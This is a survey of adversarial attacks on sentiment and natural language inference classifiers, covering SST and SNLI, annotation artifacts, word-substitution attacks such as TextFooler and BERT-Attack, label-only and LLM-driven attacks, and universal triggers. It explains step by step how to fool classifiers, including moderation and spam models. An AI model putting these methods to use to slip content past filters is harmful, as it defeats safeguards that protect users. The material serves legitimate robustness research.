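# Measuring the adversarial robustness of sentiment analysis and natural language inference models

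## The two tasks, their datasets and the kinds of attack

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" and "negative". Its adversarial robustness is how well it predicts the correct label when someone alters the text to make it fail. To measure this, researchers take a trained classifier, called the victim model, change a few words or letters in texts that it classifies correctly, and count how many predictions become wrong. An altered text is an adversarial example if the victim model misclassifies it even though the correct label has not changed.

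Keeping the correct label unchanged is harder with text than with images. Someone attacking an image classifier can shift every pixel by an amount that no viewer would notice. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, start from the fact that readers can see every change to a text, and that replacing one word can reverse its meaning. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, give the example of a model that infers gender from a sentence. An attacker who replaces "she" with "he" will change the prediction but won't have shown a flaw in the model, because the correct answer has changed too.

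Most of this work uses sentiment classification, natural language inference, or both. In sentiment classification, the model labels a text positive or negative according to the opinion it expresses. "I liked every single minute of this film" is positive, and "I didn't like a single minute of this film" is negative, though the two sentences share most of their words.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

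### The Stanford Sentiment Treebank

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) for studying how the sentiment of a sentence arises from its parts. Many classifiers at the time ignored word order, and accuracy at classifying single sentences as positive or negative had stayed below 80% for several years.

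Socher and colleagues started with 10,662 snippets from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative, which Bo Pang and Lillian Lee had published in 2005. They used a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, to divide each snippet into nested phrases. The parser also split about 1,100 snippets into several sentences, which brought the total to 11,855 sentences. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, rated each of the 215,154 distinct phrases in these sentences.

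The workers saw the phrases in random order and rated each one on a 25-position slider that ran from "very negative" to "very positive" and started at neutral. Their ratings record how readers judged the words alone, whereas Pang and Lee's earlier labels recorded the overall verdict of the review each snippet came from. Judged this way, many of the sentences were neutral.

Most workers put the slider on one of a few marks and seldom used the extremes, so Socher and colleagues merged the 25 positions into five classes. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the class boundaries as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentence that calls a film "a failure as straight drama" scores 0.22 and counts as negative, while one about a violent film with "an unlikely, but likable, hero" scores 0.49 and counts as neutral.

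Most attack studies use the two-class version, SST-2, which leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total. It merges the two positive classes into one and the two negative classes into one. It drops a sentence scored 0.59 but keeps one scored 0.61 as positive, so it still contains sentences that readers found only faintly positive.

| Version | Classes | Training | Development | Test |
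|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five-class | 5 | 8,544 | 1,101 | 2,210 |
| SST-2, whole sentences | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 |
| SST-2 in GLUE | 2 | about 67,000 | 872 | about 1,800 |

The last row describes the version of SST-2 in *GLUE* (2018), a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks on which researchers compare models. Its training count, as *ElaLoRA* (2025) tabulates it, is ten times larger than the original's because it includes labelled phrases as well as whole sentences. GLUE's organisers have not published the test labels, and *EmbBERT* (2025) follows earlier work in testing on the development set. An attacker has to know the true label to tell whether a prediction is wrong, so anyone who attacks the GLUE version is likely to be using the 872 development sentences. A result "on SST-2" may therefore be based on 872 sentences, on 1,821, or on a random sample of either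 set.

The 872 sentences are nearly balanced, with 444 positive and 428 negative, and the accuracies that Arockiaraj and colleagues report for each class are fractions of these counts. A single sentence therefore changes overall accuracy by about 0.11 percentage points and class accuracy, meaning accuracy on the inputs of one true class, by about 0.23 points.

### The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus

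Before 2015, hand-labelled datasets for natural language inference held a few thousand examples at most, too few to train a neural network well. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing.

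The premises are photo captions, nearly all from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 images. Using captions reduced a long-standing ambiguity about whether two sentences refer to the same thing. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. When both sentences describe one photograph, the annotator can usually assume that they refer to the same things.

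About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a caption without its photograph and had to write three new captions: one that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (might be true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false). The three classes are almost equal in size by design, because every caption called for one sentence of each kind. The hypotheses averaged 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 14.1 for the premises.

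Bowman and colleagues then sent about a tenth of the pairs, including all of the development and test sets, to four more workers each. Together with the author's label, this gave each pair five votes, and a label with at least three became the gold label. About 2% of these pairs had no majority, and the researchers left them out of their own experiments.

The votes also show how much people agreed on the labels before any attack. All five votes matched on 58.3% of the pairs, and the gold label differed from the author's label on 6.8%. Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding one. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction,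 so an attacker who reworded this pair would start from a disputed label.

### Why attackers chose this pair

Both datasets are useful mostly for practical reasons, though neither was meant for attacks. They are public and come with fixed splits, and so many researchers have trained models on them that a newcomer can tell whether a victim model is typical. They also complement each other, since sentiment analysis has one text and two labels, while natural language inference has two texts and three labels.

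In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues attacked models trained on SNLI and on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. Zang and colleagues added SST-2, which has shorter texts than IMDB. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) still uses SST-2 and SNLI, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses SNLI's development set to evaluate large language models.

Text length was the reason for wanting a second sentiment dataset. Zang and colleagues count an average of 234 words in an IMDB review, 17 in an SST-2 sentence and 8 in an SNLI sentence. Attackers usually limit the share of words they may replace, because heavy rewriting makes a text useless as a test. With a 20% limit, they can replace 46 words in a 234-word review but only three in a 17-word sentence. Zang and colleagues conclude that SST-2 is harder to attack than IMDB.

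Alzantot and colleagues gave the same explanation for their results. Their attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews and 70% of the SNLI pairs, where it could change up to a quarter of the words in a hypothesis, or about two words out of an average of nine. But the two experiments differed in more than text length. The victim models had different architectures, and on SNLI the attack had to turn entailment into contradiction or the reverse, so a prediction of neutral counted as a failure.

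Short texts can also be easier to attack. Liang and colleagues limited each attack to 100 queries, where a query is one request to the victim model for a prediction. Against BERT, a widely used language model, their method succeeded on 30.6% of SST-2 sentences but only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, which are much longer. A hundred queries are enough to try several replacements for every word of a short sentence, but not for every word of a long review. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is at best suggestive evidence that short texts help an attacker who is allowed few queries, even though they seem to hinder one who is allowed few changes.

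### Annotation artifacts in SNLI

Bowman and colleagues had workers write true, possible and false hypotheses one after another, and the workers fell into quick formulas that left patterns in the wording. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. A model can use them to predict the label without the reasoning that the task is supposed to require.

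To find them, Gururangan and colleagues scored how strongly each word goes with each class, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The score is zero when a word appears in a class as often as chance would predict, and it rises as the word appears there more often. Adding 100 to every count before computing the score kept rare words from topping the list by accident.

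The words most strongly associated with each label make the workers' methods easy to guess. To write something certainly true, workers used more general terms, replacing a dog with "animal", a guitar with "instrument", and an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail the caption could not settle, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For a false sentence, they negated something or said the people in the photograph were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these word choices, since their example of a true caption contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

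A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and entailed ones tend to be short. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two classes. This suggests that some workers just deleted words from the caption.

Training a classifier on the hypotheses alone shows how much these clues reveal about the label. If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, the classifier could do no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 34.3% on SNLI's test set. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% with fastText, a simple program that works from single words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0% with a neural network, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large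 Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 72% with BERT. BERT is far more capable than fastText but scores only about five points higher, so most of the clues are probably in plain word choice.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten inference datasets. On SICK and MPE, for which people only judged ready-made pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis did no better than guessing the most common label, while on SNLI it scored twice as high as that baseline. This suggests that the clues come from asking people to write sentences to fit a given label. That can't be the only source, because the hypothesis-only model also beat the baseline by 21 points on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model doesn't remove the clues. In the 2024 study, a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI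 hypotheses scored 88% on pairs written by GPT-4, higher than it scored on SNLI.

A classifier can reach 67% without the premise, but this doesn't show that ordinary inference models ignore it. To examine how those models behave, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into Easy pairs, which fastText had classified correctly, and Hard pairs, which it had not. ESIM, a leading inference model of the time, scored 92.6% on the Easy pairs and 71.3% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

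The gap partly supports them. But ESIM's 71.3% accuracy on the Hard pairs is about twice what guessing would give, and a model that used only fastText's clues would have failed on nearly all of them, so ESIM must have relied substantially on the premise. The Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, such as disputed labels, and the split cannot separate these out.

Artifacts are difficult to remove once a dataset has been built. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mainly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue to those. New models can still learn the existing clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for its hypothesis-only model.

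A word that signals a label by itself is an obvious one for an attacker to insert. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, found that the words that work best against SNLI models overlap with the known artifacts, and they link the strength of the artifacts to how much the attack harms each class. "Sleeping" signals contradiction in SNLI only because of how the workers wrote their sentences. SST also has words that signal a label, such as "dull" and "wonderful", but they signal it to human readers too, so adding one to a sentence may change the correct label along with the prediction.

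### The vocabulary of attacks

Here *f* is the victim model, *x* the original text, *y* its true label and *x′* the altered text. Attacks differ in what the attacker can find out about *f*, which wrong answers count as success, and whether the attacker must run a new search for each *x* to find *x′*.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast the model's error changes as the numbers representing a word change, which suggests which replacement would increase the error most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in texts and read the output. Liang and colleagues divide black-box attacks into soft-label attacks, which receive the probability of each label, and hard-label attacks, which receive only the predicted label.

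An attacker who sees the model's probabilities learns much more than one who sees only its labels. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a premise and hypothesis about Bin Ladin's agenda that BERT labels as entailment with 92% confidence. Replacing the full stop at the end of the hypothesis with the letter "g" changes the prediction to neutral, with 58% confidence. An attacker who sees these probabilities can delete one word at a time and use the drop from 92% to find where the model is most sensitive. An attacker who sees only labels gets "entailment" after every attempt until one succeeds. Liang and colleagues call this hard-label setting the most restrictive and the most realistic.

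An attacker with little or no access to the victim model can use a transfer-based attack, preparing adversarial examples against a different model in the hope that they also fool the victim. *SEP-Attack* (2026) tests this on victims from LSTMs to large language models. Access to the training data is separate from access to the model. Singla and colleagues attack without the data, but they need gradients and the victim's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers.

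An untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, while a targeted attack succeeds only if *f*(*x′*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label chosen beforehand. The two are equivalent on SST-2 because each example has only one wrong label. Each SNLI example has two, and a targeted attack is at least as hard as an untargeted one.

A reimplemented attack may not have the same goal as the original. The original SNLI attack by Alzantot and colleagues was targeted, aiming to change entailment to contradiction or the reverse. The recipe named after Alzantot in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. Success rates from the library are therefore not comparable with the original 70%, even though the name and the dataset are the same. Chen and colleagues also count a change to any wrong label as a success.

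Most attacks work on one input at a time, and the altered wording that fools the model on one sentence is of no use for the next. A universal attack looks instead for one fixed string, a universal trigger, that pushes predictions towards a chosen label when it is added to any input. In the notation of Arockiaraj and colleagues, the attacker looks for the string *t* that minimises the average loss

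E [ L( *f*(*x*; *t*), *ŷ* ) ]

over the inputs *x* of a dataset. Here *t* stands for the string and *ŷ* for the label the attacker wants, the semicolon means that the two texts are joined, and the loss L is small when the model predicts *ŷ*. One such string for film reviews is "zoning tapping fiennes", which turns positive predictions negative. The search is expensive, but it happens once, and afterwards anybody can paste the string in front of a text without any access to the model.

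Attacks also differ in whether they change characters, words or whole sentences. On SNLI, they differ in which sentence they alter as well. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the hypothesis, and the TextAttack recipe does the same. Chen and colleagues trained their attacker on both sentences. All of these methods tailor their inputs to a given model or dataset. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) instead compares models on ready-made adversarial test sets.

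### The usual victim models

The attacked models range from small networks trained on one task to general-purpose language models. ESIM comes from *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016), which says that SNLI's size made it possible to train such complex inference models.

| Victim model | How it works |
|---|---|
| LSTM, BiLSTM | Processes the words in order and carries a running memory; a BiLSTM does so in both directions |
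| TextCNN, WordCNN | Applies learned filters to short runs of neighbouring words |
| Decomposable attention | Matches words of the premise with words of the hypothesis, with little regard to their order |
| ESIM | Encodes both sentences with BiLSTMs, then compares them word by word |
| BERT | Learns general language patterns from a large body of unlabelled text, then trains further on the task |
| DistilBERT, ALBERT | Lighter variants of BERT |
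| Large language models | Answer from a written instruction ("zero-shot") or after further training on the task ("fine-tuned") |

The older and newer classifiers have fairly similar accuracy on unaltered text. Zang and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly, and found that a BiLSTM scored 83.75% on SST-2 and 84.43% on SNLI, while BERT scored 90.28% and 89.58%.

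Researchers have recently begun attacking large language models too. Those that Liang and colleagues attacked include Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, a small model by 2026 standards. Within 100 queries, their attack succeeded on 52.6% of SST-2 sentences when Qwen2.5 was used zero-shot and on 29.6% after it was fine-tuned. The rate after fine-tuning is close to the 30.6% for BERT, a much smaller and older model also trained on the task.

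## Attacks that alter each input separately

Most attacks on sentiment and inference models replace words, and they follow much the same procedure. The attacker takes one text that the victim model classifies correctly, works out which words the prediction depends on, and tries substitutes for those words until the predicted label changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a simple form of it in their attack TextFooler:

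1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes one word at a time, sends the shortened text to the victim model and records how far the probability of the true label falls.
2. Propose replacements. Starting with the highest-ranked word, the attacker lists up to 50 words of similar meaning. Function words such as "the" stay as they are.
3. Discard the unsuitable ones. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word. The altered sentence must also score as similar in meaning according to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into numbers so that a program can compare it with another.
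4. Test the rest on the victim model. If any of them changes the label, the attacker picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and the attack has succeeded. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the true label's probability most and moves on to the next word.
5. Give up when the words, or the permitted queries, run out.

The score in the first step is

I(*w*) = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *w*)

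where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the victim model gives the true label *y*. If deleting a word is enough to change the label, TextFooler adds the amount by which the new label's probability rose, which pushes that word further up the ranking.

*TextAttack* shows the result of this attack on a five-word film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", which a BERT classifier labels positive with 99% confidence. The figures for the steps in between are illustrative. Deleting "perfect" might lower the probability of "positive" to 60%, while deleting any other word lowers it by a point or two, so the attacker tries to replace "perfect" first. Its neighbours might include "flawless", "ideal", "spotless" and "perfectly". The part-of-speech rule removes "perfectly", an adverb, and the attacker tests the other three. The probability of "positive" might still be 97% with "flawless" and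 85% with "ideal". With "spotless", the classifier predicts negative with 100% confidence, so the attack ends after nine queries: one for the original, five for the deletions and three for the replacements.

If "spotless" had failed too, the attacker would have kept "ideal" and moved on to "performance". Programmers call this search greedy because it makes the change that looks best at each step and never undoes one.

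To test how much the ranking matters, Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random. BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI was then 59.2%, compared with 4.0% for the full method. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, found a smaller effect with their attack on MultiNLI, an inference dataset drawn from several kinds of writing and speech. BERT kept 7.9% accuracy when the attack began with the most important words, 20.2% when it took them in random order, and 27.2% when it began with the least important. But this attack could change more words when the order was poor, and it changed 15.0% of them in the last case, compared with 8.8% in the first. A good ranking may therefore matter more for reducing the number of edits than for making an attack possible.

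### Where the replacement words come from

TextFooler and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues both find substitute words using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors are risky for this purpose because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts and so end up close together. Both attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. The genetic attack takes the eight nearest words within a fixed distance and keeps the four that a language model rates most likely in that position.

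A synonym list of this kind takes no account of the sentence. Li and colleagues used BERT to propose replacements that fit the context. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and it can list the most probable words for any position in a sentence. Their method, BERT-Attack, ranks the words in a sentence by how far the victim model's score for the true label drops when each one is masked. It leaves the sentence unmasked when it looks for replacements. If the last word of "I like the cat" were masked, nothing in the sentence would favor "cat" over "dog", but with "cat" left in, BERT's suggestions stay closer to the original. Leaving the sentence unmasked also means that a single run of BERT gives suggestions for every position.

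BERT can suggest opposites, which fit a sentence as well as synonyms do. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to remove the opposites.

Zang and colleagues use HowNet, a hand-built dictionary that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if they share a part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This loose test yields about 11 candidates per word on SST-2, compared with about three from either word vectors or the thesaurus WordNet. For "pie" in one SST-2 sentence, WordNet has no synonym, while HowNet gives cheese, popcorn, ham, pizza and dozens of others. These are all foods but hardly synonyms, so whether a swap keeps the meaning depends on the sentence.

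### How the attacker searches

A greedy search can get stuck because it settles one word at a time. It may never try two replacements that would change the label together if neither looks promising alone. Alzantot et al. and Zang et al. address this by working on many versions of the sentence at once.

The genetic attack imitates natural selection. It starts with 60 altered versions of the text and scores each by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label the attacker wants. The highest-scoring version goes into the next generation unchanged. Each of the others is a "child" of two versions, with higher-scoring versions more likely to be chosen as parents. The child takes each word from one parent or the other, and then one more word is replaced. The attack stops when the best version gets the wanted label, or after 20 generations. In one SNLI example, the premise was "A runner wearing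 purple strives for the finish line", and changing only "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis changed the model's prediction from entailment with 86% confidence to contradiction with 43%.

Particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues adapted from a method modelled on flocks of birds, also works on 60 versions of the text for up to 20 rounds. The program records the best wording each version has had so far and the best found across all versions. In every round, each version may copy words from either. It draws more on its own best wording early on, which keeps the versions spread out, and more on the group's best later. Random replacements add variety, but they become less likely as a version moves away from the original text.

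*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021) uses a beam search that keeps the three best partial results as it goes through the words in order, where a greedy search keeps only one. It also keeps the sentences from the previous step, so that a bad early choice does less harm.

Attacks that work on many versions of a text need many queries. Li and colleagues count 613 queries per SNLI hypothesis for the genetic attack, 60 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack. *TextAttack* tested 100 long film reviews instead of 1,000 because the genetic and particle-swarm attacks could take more than four days to process 1,000.

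These attacks may succeed because of the extra searching or because of the words they have to choose from. Zang and colleagues ran different combinations of word source and search method, each on 1,000 correctly classified inputs. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Victim and dataset | WordNet, greedy | WordNet, particle swarm | HowNet, greedy | HowNet, particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
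| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 57.7 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 64.6 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| BERT, SNLI | 52.7 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 78.9 |

The search method and the supply of words both matter, and switching to HowNet gives the larger gain in three of the four rows. In the fourth, BERT on SST-2, the better search adds 16 points and HowNet's larger supply of words adds about 10.

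In the same experiment, Zang and colleagues also report results for the genetic search with HowNet words, but the six figures are identical to those for particle-swarm search with word vectors, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. Zhao and colleagues make it possible to compare the two searches because they gave every attack the same substitutes, drawn from HowNet and WordNet together. Against BERT on SST-2, the genetic search succeeded on 87.1% of inputs and the particle swarm on 90.9%, a gap of 3.8 points. The gap was 25 points in Zang and colleagues' main comparison, where each attack used its own words. On SNLI, sharing the substitutes reduced the gap from about 35 points to 14. Most of the particle swarm's apparent lead over the genetic attack thus came from the dictionary.

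### What the attacker can see

All the attacks described so far are black-box attacks that rely on the victim model's probabilities. Newer papers sometimes name this level of access differently. For example, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) calls it "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for attackers who see only the model's predictions.

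An attacker who sees only labels needs a different way to find the important words. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, searches for words that are enough to keep the prediction unchanged. It keeps a small set of words, masks others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. In the fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserves the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough to pass a threshold. Keeping "great" and "character" together does pass, so the attack looks for replacements for those two words. An adaptive sampling rule assigns more queries to the sets that are hardest to tell apart.

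With 100 queries per input, PivotAttack succeeded on 25.8% of SNLI inputs against BERT, and seven other label-only attacks succeeded on 22.1% to 25.5%. The gap was wider on SST-2, where PivotAttack succeeded on 30.6% of inputs and the others on 17.8% to 27.2%. Choosing the right words to change probably matters less on SNLI because its hypotheses have only a few words.

BERT-Attack needed only 16 queries on average to reduce BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 7.4%. This suggests how much access to the probabilities helps an attack, though the two attacks also differ in which words they can use and how much they may change the input.

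### Four components that define an attack

With so many interchangeable parts, a name like "the genetic attack" doesn't tell a reader exactly what someone ran. *TextAttack* divides any such attack into four components:

- The goal function decides whether an altered text counts as a success, and it also scores failed attempts so that the search can tell which came closest.
- The constraints decide which altered texts are acceptable.
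- The transformation produces candidate changes, for example by swapping a word for its neighbours in a vector space.
- The search method decides which candidates to try on the victim model, and in what order.

The library's versions of the four attacks look like this. All of them aim for any wrong label, and none may touch function words.

| Attack | Main constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
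| Genetic | At most 20% of words changed; limit on word-vector distance; language-model check | Nearest counter-fitted vectors | Genetic |
| TextFooler | Limit on word-vector distance; same part of speech; sentence similarity | Nearest counter-fitted vectors | Greedy, by importance |
| BERT-Attack | At most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity | BERT's suggestions | Greedy, by importance |
| Particle swarm | No word changed twice | Words with the same HowNet sememes | Particle swarm |

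TextFooler and the genetic attack use the same transformation but differ in their search and constraints. Researchers can build a new attack from existing parts. An example in the TextAttack documentation uses a single command to combine WordNet synonyms, a greedy search, a limit on the number of edits and a rule that at most 75% of the words may change.

The documentation advises against comparing these ready-made attacks directly. If one succeeds more often than another, it may have a better search method, a better source of replacement words or looser constraints. The same constraint can also affect results on two datasets very differently. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence-similarity rule, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, the Rotten Tomatoes collection from which SST took its sentences, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They explain that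 the sentence encoder is not very sensitive to changes of meaning in texts as short as SNLI's, so the rule blocked few attacks there that would otherwise have succeeded.

Others can therefore repeat an attack only if its description gives the settings of all four components, along with the victim model, the sample of inputs and the query limit.

### Results on SST-2 and SNLI

The table below gives the results of the four attacks against models from 2020 or earlier. These results are useful as history and for checking reimplementations, but they don't describe current systems. All the SNLI figures come from attacks that edited the hypothesis, which is the usual practice.

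| Attack | Who ran it | Victim | Inputs per dataset | Goal on SNLI | Success on SST-2 | Success on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Alzantot and colleagues | Small network that sums word vectors | 500 | Chosen label | not tested | 70.0% |
| Genetic | Zang and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | Chosen label | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| Genetic, faster version | *TextAttack* | BERT | 1,000 | Any wrong label | 46.5% | 74.9% |
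| TextFooler | Jin and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | Any wrong label | not tested | 95.5% |
| TextFooler | *TextAttack* | BERT | 1,000 | Any wrong label | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| BERT-Attack | Li and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | Any wrong label | not tested | 91.7% |
| Particle swarm | Zang and colleagues | BERT | 1,000 | Chosen label | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| Particle swarm | *TextAttack* | BERT | 1,000 | Any wrong label | 91.3% | 91.8% |

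Jin et al. and Li et al. report accuracies rather than success rates. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 4.0% under TextFooler and to 7.4% under BERT-Attack, and the success rates in the table are calculated from these accuracies.

Zang and colleagues found that the genetic attack worked much better on SST-2 than on SNLI, while *TextAttack* reported the opposite with the same kind of victim model and the same number of inputs. A likely reason is that Zang and colleagues required one chosen wrong label on SNLI, while *TextAttack* accepted either wrong label. This difference disappears on SST-2, which has only two labels. The particle-swarm results fit this explanation well, since the success rate on SNLI was 13 points higher in *TextAttack*, while the rate on SST-2 was nearly the same in both studies.

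This can't be the full explanation, because the genetic attack also lost 20 points on SST-2. *TextAttack* ran a faster variant of that attack with stricter language checks and expected it to succeed less often. The limit on edits may also have affected the particle swarm attack. Zang and colleagues discarded any result with more than a quarter of its words changed. This rule restricts short hypotheses most, and the library's version of the attack omits it.

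### Premise or hypothesis

Attackers on inference models usually edit the hypothesis, and *TextAttack* includes a constraint that prevents changes to the premise. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 4.0% when TextFooler edited hypotheses, but only to 20.8% when it edited premises. Li and colleagues, who report both figures, found the same pattern with their own attack and on MultiNLI.

| Attack on BERT, SNLI | Sentence edited | Average length | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
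|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Hypothesis | 8 words | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| TextFooler | Premise | 18 words | 20.8% | 33.4% | 142 |
| BERT-Attack | Hypothesis | 8 words | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| BERT-Attack | Premise | 18 words | 16.1% | 9.3% | 30 |

TextFooler failed about five times as often on premises as on hypotheses, even though it changed about six words in a typical premise and only one or two in a typical hypothesis. Based on sentence length, one would expect the opposite.

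One reason may be that a hypothesis makes one short claim, so nearly every content word bears on the label. A premise describes a whole photograph. If it mentions a child with wet hair holding a decorated beach ball, and the hypothesis is "The child is at the beach", rewording the description of the hair or the decoration should make little difference. The ranking step directs the attack away from such details, but it also leaves fewer words worth attacking.

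Annotation artifacts in the hypothesis are another likely cause. Editing the premise leaves these clues to the label intact, so a victim model that has learned them can still answer correctly however garbled the premise becomes. Editing the hypothesis can remove a clue or add a false one. If this explanation is right, the pairs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack on the premise should mostly be ones that a hypothesis-only classifier also gets right, which would be easy to check. It would also mean that some of the apparent robustness to premise edits comes from the model relying too little on the premise.

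Edits that change the correct label complicate both figures. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running. If the attacker changes the hypothesis from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", the correct label becomes neutral, so a model that switches to neutral is right. The same swap in the premise would leave the label unchanged, because a running girl is still a running kid. But changing "girl" to "kid" would alter the label when made in the premise rather than the hypothesis, so it isn't obvious that such cases are more common in one than the other overall.

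Li and colleagues had a practical reason to prefer premises, since BERT's suggestions depend on context and a very short sentence provides little. Their results partly support this. BERT-Attack did more damage than TextFooler on premises while changing less than a third as many words, but TextFooler did better on hypotheses.

### Evolutionary search and language models since 2025

Chen and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. Other recent work has returned to evolutionary search and begun to use language models to generate the altered text.

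Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a genetic attack that stores each candidate as a list of changes rather than as a full sentence. For example, a version of "green grapes are very tasty" could be stored as two entries, "apples" for the second word and "highly" for the fourth. To find a replacement, GAversary hides the word and looks for vectors that fit up to four words on either side, whereas Alzantot and colleagues looked for neighbours of the word itself. GAversary does not constrain parts of speech or sentence similarity.

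On MR, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. But GAversary changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T, and used 133 queries per text, compared with 63 and 18. The differences in accuracy therefore partly reflect how many changes and queries each attack was allowed. GAversary's result also does not improve on that of TextFooler, which in 2019 cut a BERT model's accuracy on MR to 11.5% after changing 17% of the words. Singh and colleagues did not test SST-2 or SNLI.

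Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, use language models for every step of the attack. The models rewrite a text, check that it still resembles the original, and revise it for up to eight rounds based on whether the victim model's label has changed. The attacker sees only labels. Against GPT-4o, the more elaborate of their two versions succeeded on between 47% and 97% of inputs, depending on the dataset. The datasets covered moderation, spam and fact-checking, and did not include SST-2 or SNLI.

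In *TextAttack*'s terms, the language model handles the transformation, the search and part of the constraints. This makes the attack harder to specify, because a free rewrite has no list of permitted substitutes and another model scores the similarity. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the outputs of their simpler version, they found that many were short fragments of the original message that the checking model, Llama-3-70B, had scored as highly similar.

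## Triggers that work on every input

An attacker has to search only once to find a universal trigger for a whole dataset. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the search method that later researchers have built on.

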